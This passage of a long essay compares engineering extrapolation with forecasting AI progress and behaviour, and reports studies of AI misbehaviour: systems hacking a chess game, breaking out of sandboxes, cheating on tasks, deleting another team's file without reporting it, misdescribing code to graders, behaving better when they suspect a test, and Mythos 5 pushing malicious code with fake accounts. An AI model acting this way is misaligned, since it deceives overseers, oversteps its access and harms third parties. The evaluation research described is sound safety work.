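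Counting this as a failed prediction by Ge and colleagues would be unfair, because they wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their fit does show this fragility, but logistic forecasts are at least as fragile. METR chose not to use a logistic partly because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimated ceilings.

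The fitting method also affected the result. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon, so the few most recent systems almost entirely determined the fit. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would have been off by only 4 minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for early and late systems. Since errors in the horizons are mostly multiplicative, the logarithm seems the better choice.

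Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting because it includes a cause. It treats the horizon as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the basic language system and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers began training into their systems in 2024. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as each new technology arrives before gains from the previous one run out. On this view, the trend continues only if there are further breakthroughs. They put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026, after which reasoning ability could not double again. Growth that stayed exponential well beyond that date would need another source.

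### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI itself is a possible source of model-form error in these forecasts. A trend line has the date as its only input, so it cannot represent AI systems helping to build their successors, just as the steady wind load assumed in the design of the Tacoma Narrows bridge could not represent the effect of the deck's own motion. If that help is substantial, the growth rate depends on how capable the systems already are.

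The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic with access to internal data. Their main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' systems gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

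METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports the general idea that AI is contributing to the acceleration. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training program with the help of either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The study covered only one task and did not include a group working without AI.

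The acceleration matters a great deal if it lasts. Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months from data that mostly predate the acceleration, which gives 48-fold growth in two years. Nobody has shown that horizons have sped up by the same factor as Anthropic's index, but if they now grow at 1.9 times the old rate, the two-year growth would be about 1,600-fold. METR's 95% interval for that factor gives a range of about 330-fold to 51,000-fold.

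Adding the speed-up from AI to the model turns part of the model-form uncertainty into parametric uncertainty, as with the drag coefficient. But the only data on the speed-up come from one company over one year, and uncertainty in this parameter alone changes the forecast by a factor of 150.

Even this calculation assumes a constant speed-up, and people who have read the same assessment disagree about that assumption. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects the speed-up to grow by default. Cotra reasons that progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' work, so to double the overall pace, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, perhaps by a factor of ten. Cotra expects better systems to speed them up further.

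Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling without any bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but such a shortage could still do so later, when AI supplies far more research labour for each experiment a company can run.

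Measurements of public systems alone could also be read as a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz rejects this reading because the scores of Anthropic's unreleased systems show faster progress. A single jump and a steeper slope imply similar capabilities after one year but very different capabilities after three.

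Knowing a mechanism does not guarantee a better forecast. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a score) would by then account for a sizeable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so quickly. That is a sensible physical limit, but progress sped up, at least at Anthropic up to October 2026.

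### Scaling laws and smooth averages

AI developers also extrapolate using scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language system's error in predicting text falls with more computing power, more data or a larger system. This error falls smoothly over a very wide range, but users care about what the system can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results and found that performance on practical tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the scaling pattern.

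Evidence from 2026 points to a similar gap between overall scores and performance on particular jobs, although it does not test scaling laws. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six AI systems on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Newsroom America reports that METR's November tests included designing new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-written designs useful.

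There is still good reason to trust a forecast of the average over many tasks more than a forecast for any one task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length would not have predicted which group it fell into. But if AI systems learn to do different tasks at unpredictable times, the total number they can do rises fairly smoothly. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though with very different absolute time horizons, so the trend does not depend on one set of tasks. It also held under every change of method that ErnestScribbler tried.

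Averaging removes only independent errors, and the teams in the second Sandia fracture challenge mostly erred in the same direction. AI systems' results on different tasks also have common causes, such as spending on computing power, training methods and now AI's own contribution to research. If one of these changes, the average trend changes too, as apparently happened when the doubling time fell from seven months to about four. With more tasks in the suite, forecasters would have measured the old rate more precisely but would still have had no warning that it was about to change.

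## Claims about AI behaviour above the tested capability level

Developers make claims about how future AI systems will behave, such as "the next system will not deceive its users", and base them largely on tests of systems they already have. A forecast that AI systems will soon complete month-long software projects does not cover whether they will do the work honestly. One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, but showing that it will not do something takes evidence about every kind of situation in which it might.

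### Translating the terms

AI developers call the trained system a model, but in engineering terms the system corresponds to the falling ball, and the model is whatever people use to predict what the system will do. For most claims about future behaviour, that model is a single assumption, often unstated.

| Engineering term | Dropped basketball | "The next system will not deceive its users" |
|---|---|---|
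| Model | Gravity-only equation | The assumption that the next system will behave in use as earlier ones did in tests |
| Parameters | Strength of gravity | Rate of deception in each kind of situation |
| Quantity of interest | Fall time from 100 m | How often the next system deceives users |
| Validation domain | Drops from 10 m | The systems, requests and tools in the tests |
| Application domain | Drops from 100 m | A more capable system with real users and new tools |
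| Model-form error | Missing drag | Anything that changes behaviour between the tests and real use |

Taken literally, "will not" means a rate of exactly zero, which no finite number of tests can establish. A testable claim needs a limit above zero, such as less than one conversation in a million.

The analogy fails in several ways. Physics explains why drag matters more as height increases, but no theory connects capability to honesty, and capability is a summary of many test scores rather than a single number like height. Developers also change the system between tests. When they catch one system deceiving users, they train the next one not to, so a series of results reflects their repairs as well as any underlying trend. Some users also search for requests that make a system misbehave, whereas the wind on a bridge does not depend on where the bridge is weak.

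Measurement is also harder, because a person or a program has to judge whether an answer was deceptive, and that judgment doesn't have a known error as a stopwatch does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, used a monitor to count how often systems cheated in its cybersecurity tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating they had found by hand. AISI still describes the rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

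### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no deception. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5%,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.1%. With any higher rate, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. For n clean tests the limit is roughly 3/n.

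Uncertainty about the deception rate is parametric, and more testing reduces it, though slowly. A system that handles a million conversations a day could deceive 1,000 users daily and still be within the limit. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

Repeating a request adds less information than testing a new one. If the 3,000 tests are 30 runs of each of 100 requests, and the system always responds to a given request the same way, they count as only 100 tests and the limit is about 3%. In METR's capability tests, repeated attempts usually gave the same result, which is close to this case.

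The limit also applies only to the system the developer tested, in situations drawn the same way as the test cases. It doesn't carry over to a system with different training. Every copy of a new system shares the same weights, the numbers set during training, so a fault in them affects all the copies, just as mistaken science would disable the whole weapons stockpile in the National Research Council's example.

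### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass or fail is a crude result, because AI systems generate text partly at random. The same request might produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this by sampling many responses. If the unwanted behaviour is one specific sentence, they can instead calculate it directly from the probabilities the system assigns to each successive word.

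If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. But much of the risk usually comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to produce one, and a small test may not include any of them.

Jones and colleagues forecast how effective those requests will be. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

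ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test, plot them against the logarithm of n, where one request in n scores that high, and draw a straight line through the points. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst request in a much larger set.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one of at least 0.1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −6.9, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same.

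| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give an AI assistant, and used them to forecast how often the assistant would give a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as choosing to increase its own power or avoid being switched off. The table compares their method, which uses only the highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Errors are in powers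 of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Average error, line through the highest scores | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst harmful request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

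The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of about 50, but a minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of it. In 72% of cases, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, because a developer who underestimates it may release a system that should have been held back.

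The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test data. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, gives some support to this assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. But the tail may have another shape, or the test may be too small to reach the part where the line holds. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour. In the example above, the worst request in a million would then have an elicitation probability of 100%, not 5%, and the thousand test requests would almost certainly contain no sign of it.

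Estimating the probabilities also takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the amount needed with importance sampling. The researchers steer the system towards the harmful behaviour so that it occurs often, then correct for how much the steering raised its probability.

Neither method addresses the claim about the next system. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to up to about a thousand times as many requests, but only for the same system and the same kind of request. They didn't study what happens when users change their requests, and they note that people trying to misuse a system will adapt to it.

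### Does capability predict behaviour?

If behaviour depended on capability in some regular way, developers could plot one against the other and extend the curve. In an early test, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, told AI systems to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs, and the later o3 did so in 88%. Anyone who extended this worrying trend would have expected later systems to cheat almost every time they were losing.

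Results from late 2026 don't fit it. Anthropic puts its systems in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and counts the scenarios in which they use files or credentials from outside. The rate was 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, as reported by Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos 5.2 is also the most capable of the three at finding security flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and an engineer at Mozilla said it roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. So capability rose between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 while the rate fell by a factor of more than twelve. (The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% means nothing by itself. To detect a gap that small reliably, Anthropic would need over 100,000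 scenarios for each system.)

The security company Gray Swan compares agents, which are AI systems working on their own, from many developers on ordinary tasks that they can cheat on. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. These are some of the rates it published in December 2026.

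| System | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large differences in this table are real, but the small ones are unreliable, because a system that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The seven systems with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and within each company, stronger and weaker systems have similar rates. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying system as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated as often as the weaker Opus 5.5. This suggests that a developer's training affects cheating more than capability does, although Google's three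 systems differ widely.

The evidence so far consists only of comparisons made after the fact. Nobody has trained two equally capable systems in different ways and given both this test, so the apparent effect of training could come from something else that differs between companies. For example, some systems may be better at noticing that they are being tested.

Harm can also grow while the rate of cheating stays low. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could get worse even if systems cheat no more often, because more capable systems may find methods that cause more damage and are harder to detect. A developer whose quantity of interest is damage therefore cannot rely on a flat or falling incident rate.

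### Tests that the system can recognize

Unlike a falling basketball, an AI system can react to signs that it is being tested, such as an oddly convenient password left in an open file. Evaluation awareness is the recognition, correct or not, that a situation may be a test. It is a fault in the experiment, because the test may then measure how the system behaves when it expects to be judged. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar problem, since their software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Volkswagen's engineers added this feature deliberately, but an AI system can acquire a similar one in training without anyone intending it.

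AI systems now commonly recognise that they may be being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic also used tools that read a system's internal states to score whether a sense of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had done so in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier systems. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether those choices made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

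In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt AI systems into cheating and added a single line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but a fivefold drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

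In the same post, peralice reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a wider set of traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws. peralice has the impression that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, so much of the improvement may be confined to situations that look like traps. peralice nearly missed some of the cheating because Fable 5.2 described its solutions so plausibly that the automatic graders' warnings seemed to be false alarms. A closer look showed that the descriptions did not match the code.

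Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios too, which nobody has shown. The overall rate of 3.1% would then be a weighted average of the rates with and without suspicion.

| Assumed effect of suspecting a test | Implied rate when the system suspects nothing |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Misbehaviour becomes five times rarer | 13% |
| Misbehaviour stops entirely | 78% |

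The middle row takes its factor of five from peralice's experiment, which used an explicit statement rather than mere suspicion, so the factor may be too high. The clean record of 3,000 tests has a similar problem. If the system suspected a test in 96% of them and always behaved well when it did, only 120 tests give any information about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour in those cases is about 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% calculated from all 3,000 tests.

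These calculations assume that suspicion improves behaviour, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that suspicion can also worsen it. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the system's internet connection on. In 9 of 43 runs, the system took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

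Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in systems from other developers. A system may therefore use the belief that nothing is real to excuse bad behaviour, but may suppress that behaviour if it believes someone is grading it. A developer who knows only that a system suspected a test cannot tell which way to correct the result.

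The sandbox figures therefore have two possible explanations. Mythos 5.2 may have had better training than Mythos 5, or it may be better at recognizing the sandbox as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which one explains why newer systems behaved better in the follow-up to the July incident. Both may be true, and the published rates are not enough to tell them apart, just as drops from a single height are not enough to tell weaker gravity from drag.

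### Do the conditions for extrapolation hold?

Oliver and colleagues would allow a prediction beyond the tested range if it rests on trusted laws, if engineers know which parts of the model are weak, if the tests exercise those parts, and if each part stays within its own tested range.

This field has no law comparable to the conservation of energy. Developers know every arithmetic step that an AI system performs, but they cannot derive from those steps whether it will deceive anyone. A trend in behaviour rates is therefore only a curve fitted to past results, and the reversal between o3 and Mythos 5.2 shows that there is little reason to expect such a trend to continue.

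Evaluation awareness is one of the known weak points, and researchers could add it to the model as a parameter, as engineers did with drag. The table of implied rates above does this crudely, with one rate for suspected tests, another for everything else, and a factor that connects them. The factor can be measured in principle, but its current value comes from one task and one system, and even its direction is uncertain in other settings.

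The tests often fail to exercise the behaviour that matters. A system that cannot find a way out of its sandbox will have a clean record whatever its training has taught it, just as dropping a bowling ball from 10 m gives almost no information about drag. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The system being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A weaker system with the same inclination might have failed the task without revealing that inclination.

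Of these requirements, AI systems come closest to meeting the one that parts stay within their tested range. Much of what people will ask of the next system, such as summarizing a report or fixing a small bug, resembles what they ask of today's. Predictions about how it will handle these requests hardly extrapolate, even though the system as a whole is new. Predictions about long, unsupervised projects with access to other people's computers do extrapolate, and those are the tasks people will want a more capable system for.

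### The case that behaviour carries over

Engineers usually have to extrapolate from the laboratory to the real structure in one jump, while AI developers can move in short steps. They build each system with much the same data and methods as the last, and they can compare the two before going further. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in capability but had nearly the same rates in both the sandbox test and the Gray Swan test. If every step changes behaviour this little, one system's record is good evidence of how the next will behave.

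What a system learns in training also spreads beyond the training examples. The clearest evidence is an August 2026 study by Anthropic, in which systems that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Honest habits may spread in the same way. Because Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, OpenAI's low rates can't come from practising on them. Those rates are some evidence that training against cheating works beyond the training examples.

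Interpretability, the study of a system's internal workings, could supply the missing cause. In the damper example, the analyst could defend a prediction for a heavier mass after noticing that the fluid warmed up. Suppose researchers found the internal process behind honest answers, and showed that it worked the same way in two successive systems and did not depend on the system suspecting a test. They would then have a comparable reason to expect honesty in the second system. Anthropic's internal readings of evaluation awareness are a step in this direction because they can detect a suspicion that the system never states, but they are far from explaining honesty.

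### The case that it does not

Training a system until it passes its tests has the same weakness as calibrating a model. The experimenter who fitted gravity to drops from 10 m removed every visible error, but most of the error at 100 m remained. A developer who trains against every failure the tests reveal will likewise get good results on similar tests, but a system that is honest only when it suspects a test would get the same results as one that is always honest. Training rewards both equally, so more training does not favour the always-honest system.

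A short step can also bring a large change in behaviour. peralice had published a post on how systems often keep cheating when they are obviously being tested, and four days later Fable 5.2 was an exception. Any number of tests of Fable 5.1 would have shown that an explicit warning had almost no effect, yet the next version in the series responded strongly to one. Sandbox rates also differ by a factor of twelve between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, which belong to the same series. That change was an improvement, but a method that fails to predict a large improvement would probably also fail to predict a large deterioration.

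Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that each new Anthropic system scores a little higher than the last on tests of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and that each increase looks too small to matter. Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point and is not convinced that this way of testing would catch it in advance. The same reasoning applies at least as well to tests of behaviour, where a better score might mean that the system has learned to recognize the test.

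The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because each works best on a different kind of evidence. Bad results carry over fairly well to more capable systems. A system that attacked a real developer has shown that it can do so, whatever it believed at the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the system reasoned that it was in a simulation. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a similar argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Developers may repair the fault before the next release, but they have to show that the repair works outside the tests.

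Good results carry over less well to more capable systems, because every explanation for them other than honesty becomes more plausible as capability increases. More capable systems recognize tests more often and have more ways to misbehave that no test has covered. For these claims, model-form uncertainty seems clearly larger than parametric uncertainty. Doubling the number of clean tests from 3,000 to 6,000 lowers the limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Allowing for the possibility that the system suspected a test in most of them raises the limit to 2.5%. That figure accounts for only one missing effect, and only in the existing system, not its successor.

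## Safety margins and limits on use

Developers can allow for evaluation awareness because they know it exists, but they can't calculate an allowance for an effect nobody has thought of. Engineers guard against such effects by making a structure stronger than their calculations require and limiting its use to conditions close to those they have tested.

### The factor of 1.5

Aircraft designers start from the limit load, the greatest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service. Under US regulations, an airliner's structure must carry this load without harmful permanent bending. It must also carry the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety of 1.5 for at least three seconds without breaking.

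The US Army Air Corps adopted the safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft structures in the 1930s without deriving it from an estimate of uncertainty. Historical accounts trace it largely to the aluminium alloys of the time, which broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which they began to deform permanently. A wing that only just avoided permanent bending at the limit load would therefore break at about 1.5 times that load. Regulators have kept the factor mainly because aircraft built to it have a good record.

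A factor of safety covers several errors without anyone having to know which occurred. Suppose a wing is designed for 1.5 times the strength that the calculation called for. If the real load is 15% higher than expected, the stress for a given load is 10% higher than calculated, and the metal is 10% weaker than specified, the wing needs 1.15 × 1.10 / 0.90 = 1.41 times the calculated strength, which is within the factor of 1.5.

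### Margin divided by uncertainty

A fixed safety factor may be larger than necessary for a part that engineers understand well and too small for one that they don't. The US nuclear weapons laboratories account for this with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories must judge from simulations, older tests and experiments on components whether ageing weapons would still work. They compare two numbers for each important stage of a weapon's operation. The margin M is the distance between the expected performance and the minimum that the next stage needs. The uncertainty U is how far the true performance might fall below the expected value. M/U should be greater than 1, preferably well above it.

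In the wind tunnel example, the margin was 5.3 K. To cover all but the coldest 5% of runs, the operator must allow 4.7 K for variation in the stagnation temperature, which gives a ratio of margin to uncertainty of 1.1. Adding 3.27 K for model form and 0.86 K for numerical error raises the total uncertainty, U, to 8.8 K and lowers the ratio to 0.6.

The ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, is only as reliable as the estimate of U. If U omits the error caused by missing physics, M/U will be too high, and the result will look more rigorous than a rule-of-thumb safety factor like 1.5 without being any safer.

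### A strut that is strong enough and fails

Suppose a steel rod 1 m long and 20 mm in diameter, hinged at both ends, has to support a load of 20 kN, about the weight of two tonnes. The load divided by the rod's cross-sectional area gives a stress of 64 MPa. The steel begins to deform permanently at 250 MPa, so the margin is 186 MPa.

The engineer allows for a load 20% higher than expected (13 MPa), steel 10% weaker than specified (25 MPa) and a 10% error in the stress formula, found in tests on 10 cm rods (6 MPa). These add up to U = 44 MPa, so M/U = 4.2. The rod also passes easily with a factor of safety of 1.5 on the load.

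It collapses before it carries the full load. A long, thin rod under compression can bow sideways, which engineers call buckling, and this happens at a load of

P = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel (200 GPa), L the length of the rod and I a measure of how its cross-section resists bending, here 7,850 mm⁴. The result is 15.5 kN. The strength of the steel does not appear in the formula. Switching to steel twice as strong would raise M/U to more than 6, and the rod would still buckle at 15.5 kN. The tests could not have revealed the problem, because a rod one tenth as long has a buckling load 100 times as high and would crush long before it buckled.

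An engineer who knows about buckling can easily prevent it, for example by using a rod 25 mm thick, which buckles at 38 kN, almost twice the required load. But a margin measured in stress does not protect against a failure that depends on stiffness and length, just as ample strength against a steady wind did not protect the Tacoma Narrows bridge from twisting.

Airflow can also make an aircraft twist and bend until it breaks apart, which is called flutter. Extra strength does not reliably prevent this, so US regulations set a separate speed margin. Designers must show by analysis that an airliner is free of flutter up to 15% above its design dive speed, which is already well above the speeds it should reach in normal service. Regulators could set this margin only because they already knew about flutter.

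### Widening the range in steps

Test pilots approach the dive speed gradually. At a low speed, the pilot or an onboard device shakes the aircraft, and instruments record the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. Engineers on the ground plot the damping against speed and decide whether the pilot may fly slightly faster.

Suppose the damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 330 and 4% at 360. A straight line through these points reaches 3% at 390 knots and zero at 480, where flutter begins. If the rule is to stop at 3%, the pilot may try 390 knots but go no faster. If the damping there is 2%, it is falling more steeply than predicted, and the engineers stop the tests to find out why.

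This procedure relies less on the model than a single jump to full speed would, because each prediction covers only a small increase in speed and engineers check it at once with a measurement. It is still dangerous. In 1938, a Junkers Ju 90 airliner fluttered and crashed during such tests. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, warns that engineers cannot accurately extrapolate damping trends from lower speeds, and that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. The method works when a quantity that engineers measure changes noticeably before the danger arrives, and when the steps are small enough for them to notice the change in time.

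### Retesting after a fourfold increase

AI developers also move in steps, and some have written rules for when a new system needs a full set of tests. For several years, Anthropic based its rule on effective compute, which Cotra describes as the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses in training and finds a method that makes training twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

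The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even mid-training, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months. The online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's explanation that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The post criticizes the new rule as weaker and objects that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

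Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both triggers. It measured improvements after the main training in calendar time because the company had no metric for them. If a system reached neither trigger, the policy required no further testing, although the official responsible for the policy could order it.

A fourfold step in effective compute is hard to compare with 30 knots of airspeed. Aircraft engineers can calculate roughly how flutter depends on airspeed, but nobody has shown that a fourfold rise in effective compute brings a fixed increase in danger. Even the size of the rise in compute depends on how a developer measures it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient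 in one with 100,000 times the computing power. A developer that measured the gain in small runs would record almost no change, even though the gain at full scale would be enough to require a new assessment.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that, unlike the Celsius scale, no scale of AI capability has units of constant size. A ten-point increase on a benchmark may be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. If so, nobody can tell whether two steps are the same size. A stepwise rule can still work if the tests directly measure what is dangerous, such as whether a system can help someone make a weapon. Developers then need the scale only to decide when to test, and they can test more often to be safe.

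### Computing power as a measure of distance

Computing power alone is a poor guide to capability, though outsiders could check it much more easily than effective compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training and so fell below the threshold that California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses to define a frontier model.

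An example from Anthropic's current policy shows how quickly effective compute can outgrow computing power. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. Computing power then takes 15 months to quadruple, while effective compute quadruples in 7.6 months and grows 16-fold in 15 months. If better algorithms doubled the overall rate of progress while computing power grew as before, effective compute would grow 256-fold in the same 15 months. A rule that required new tests after each fourfold increase in computing power would not require any until the end of that period.

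Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers set shared limits partly in terms of pretraining loss. This is a system's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning, and it reflects some algorithmic progress but none of the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI systems, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

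| System | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, and warns that limiting loss could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limit the industry adopts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also notes that the capability scores came from different test configurations. But a 22-point gap in scores at almost the same loss is hard to explain by configuration alone, and three Claude Sonnet models show a smaller gap of the same kind.

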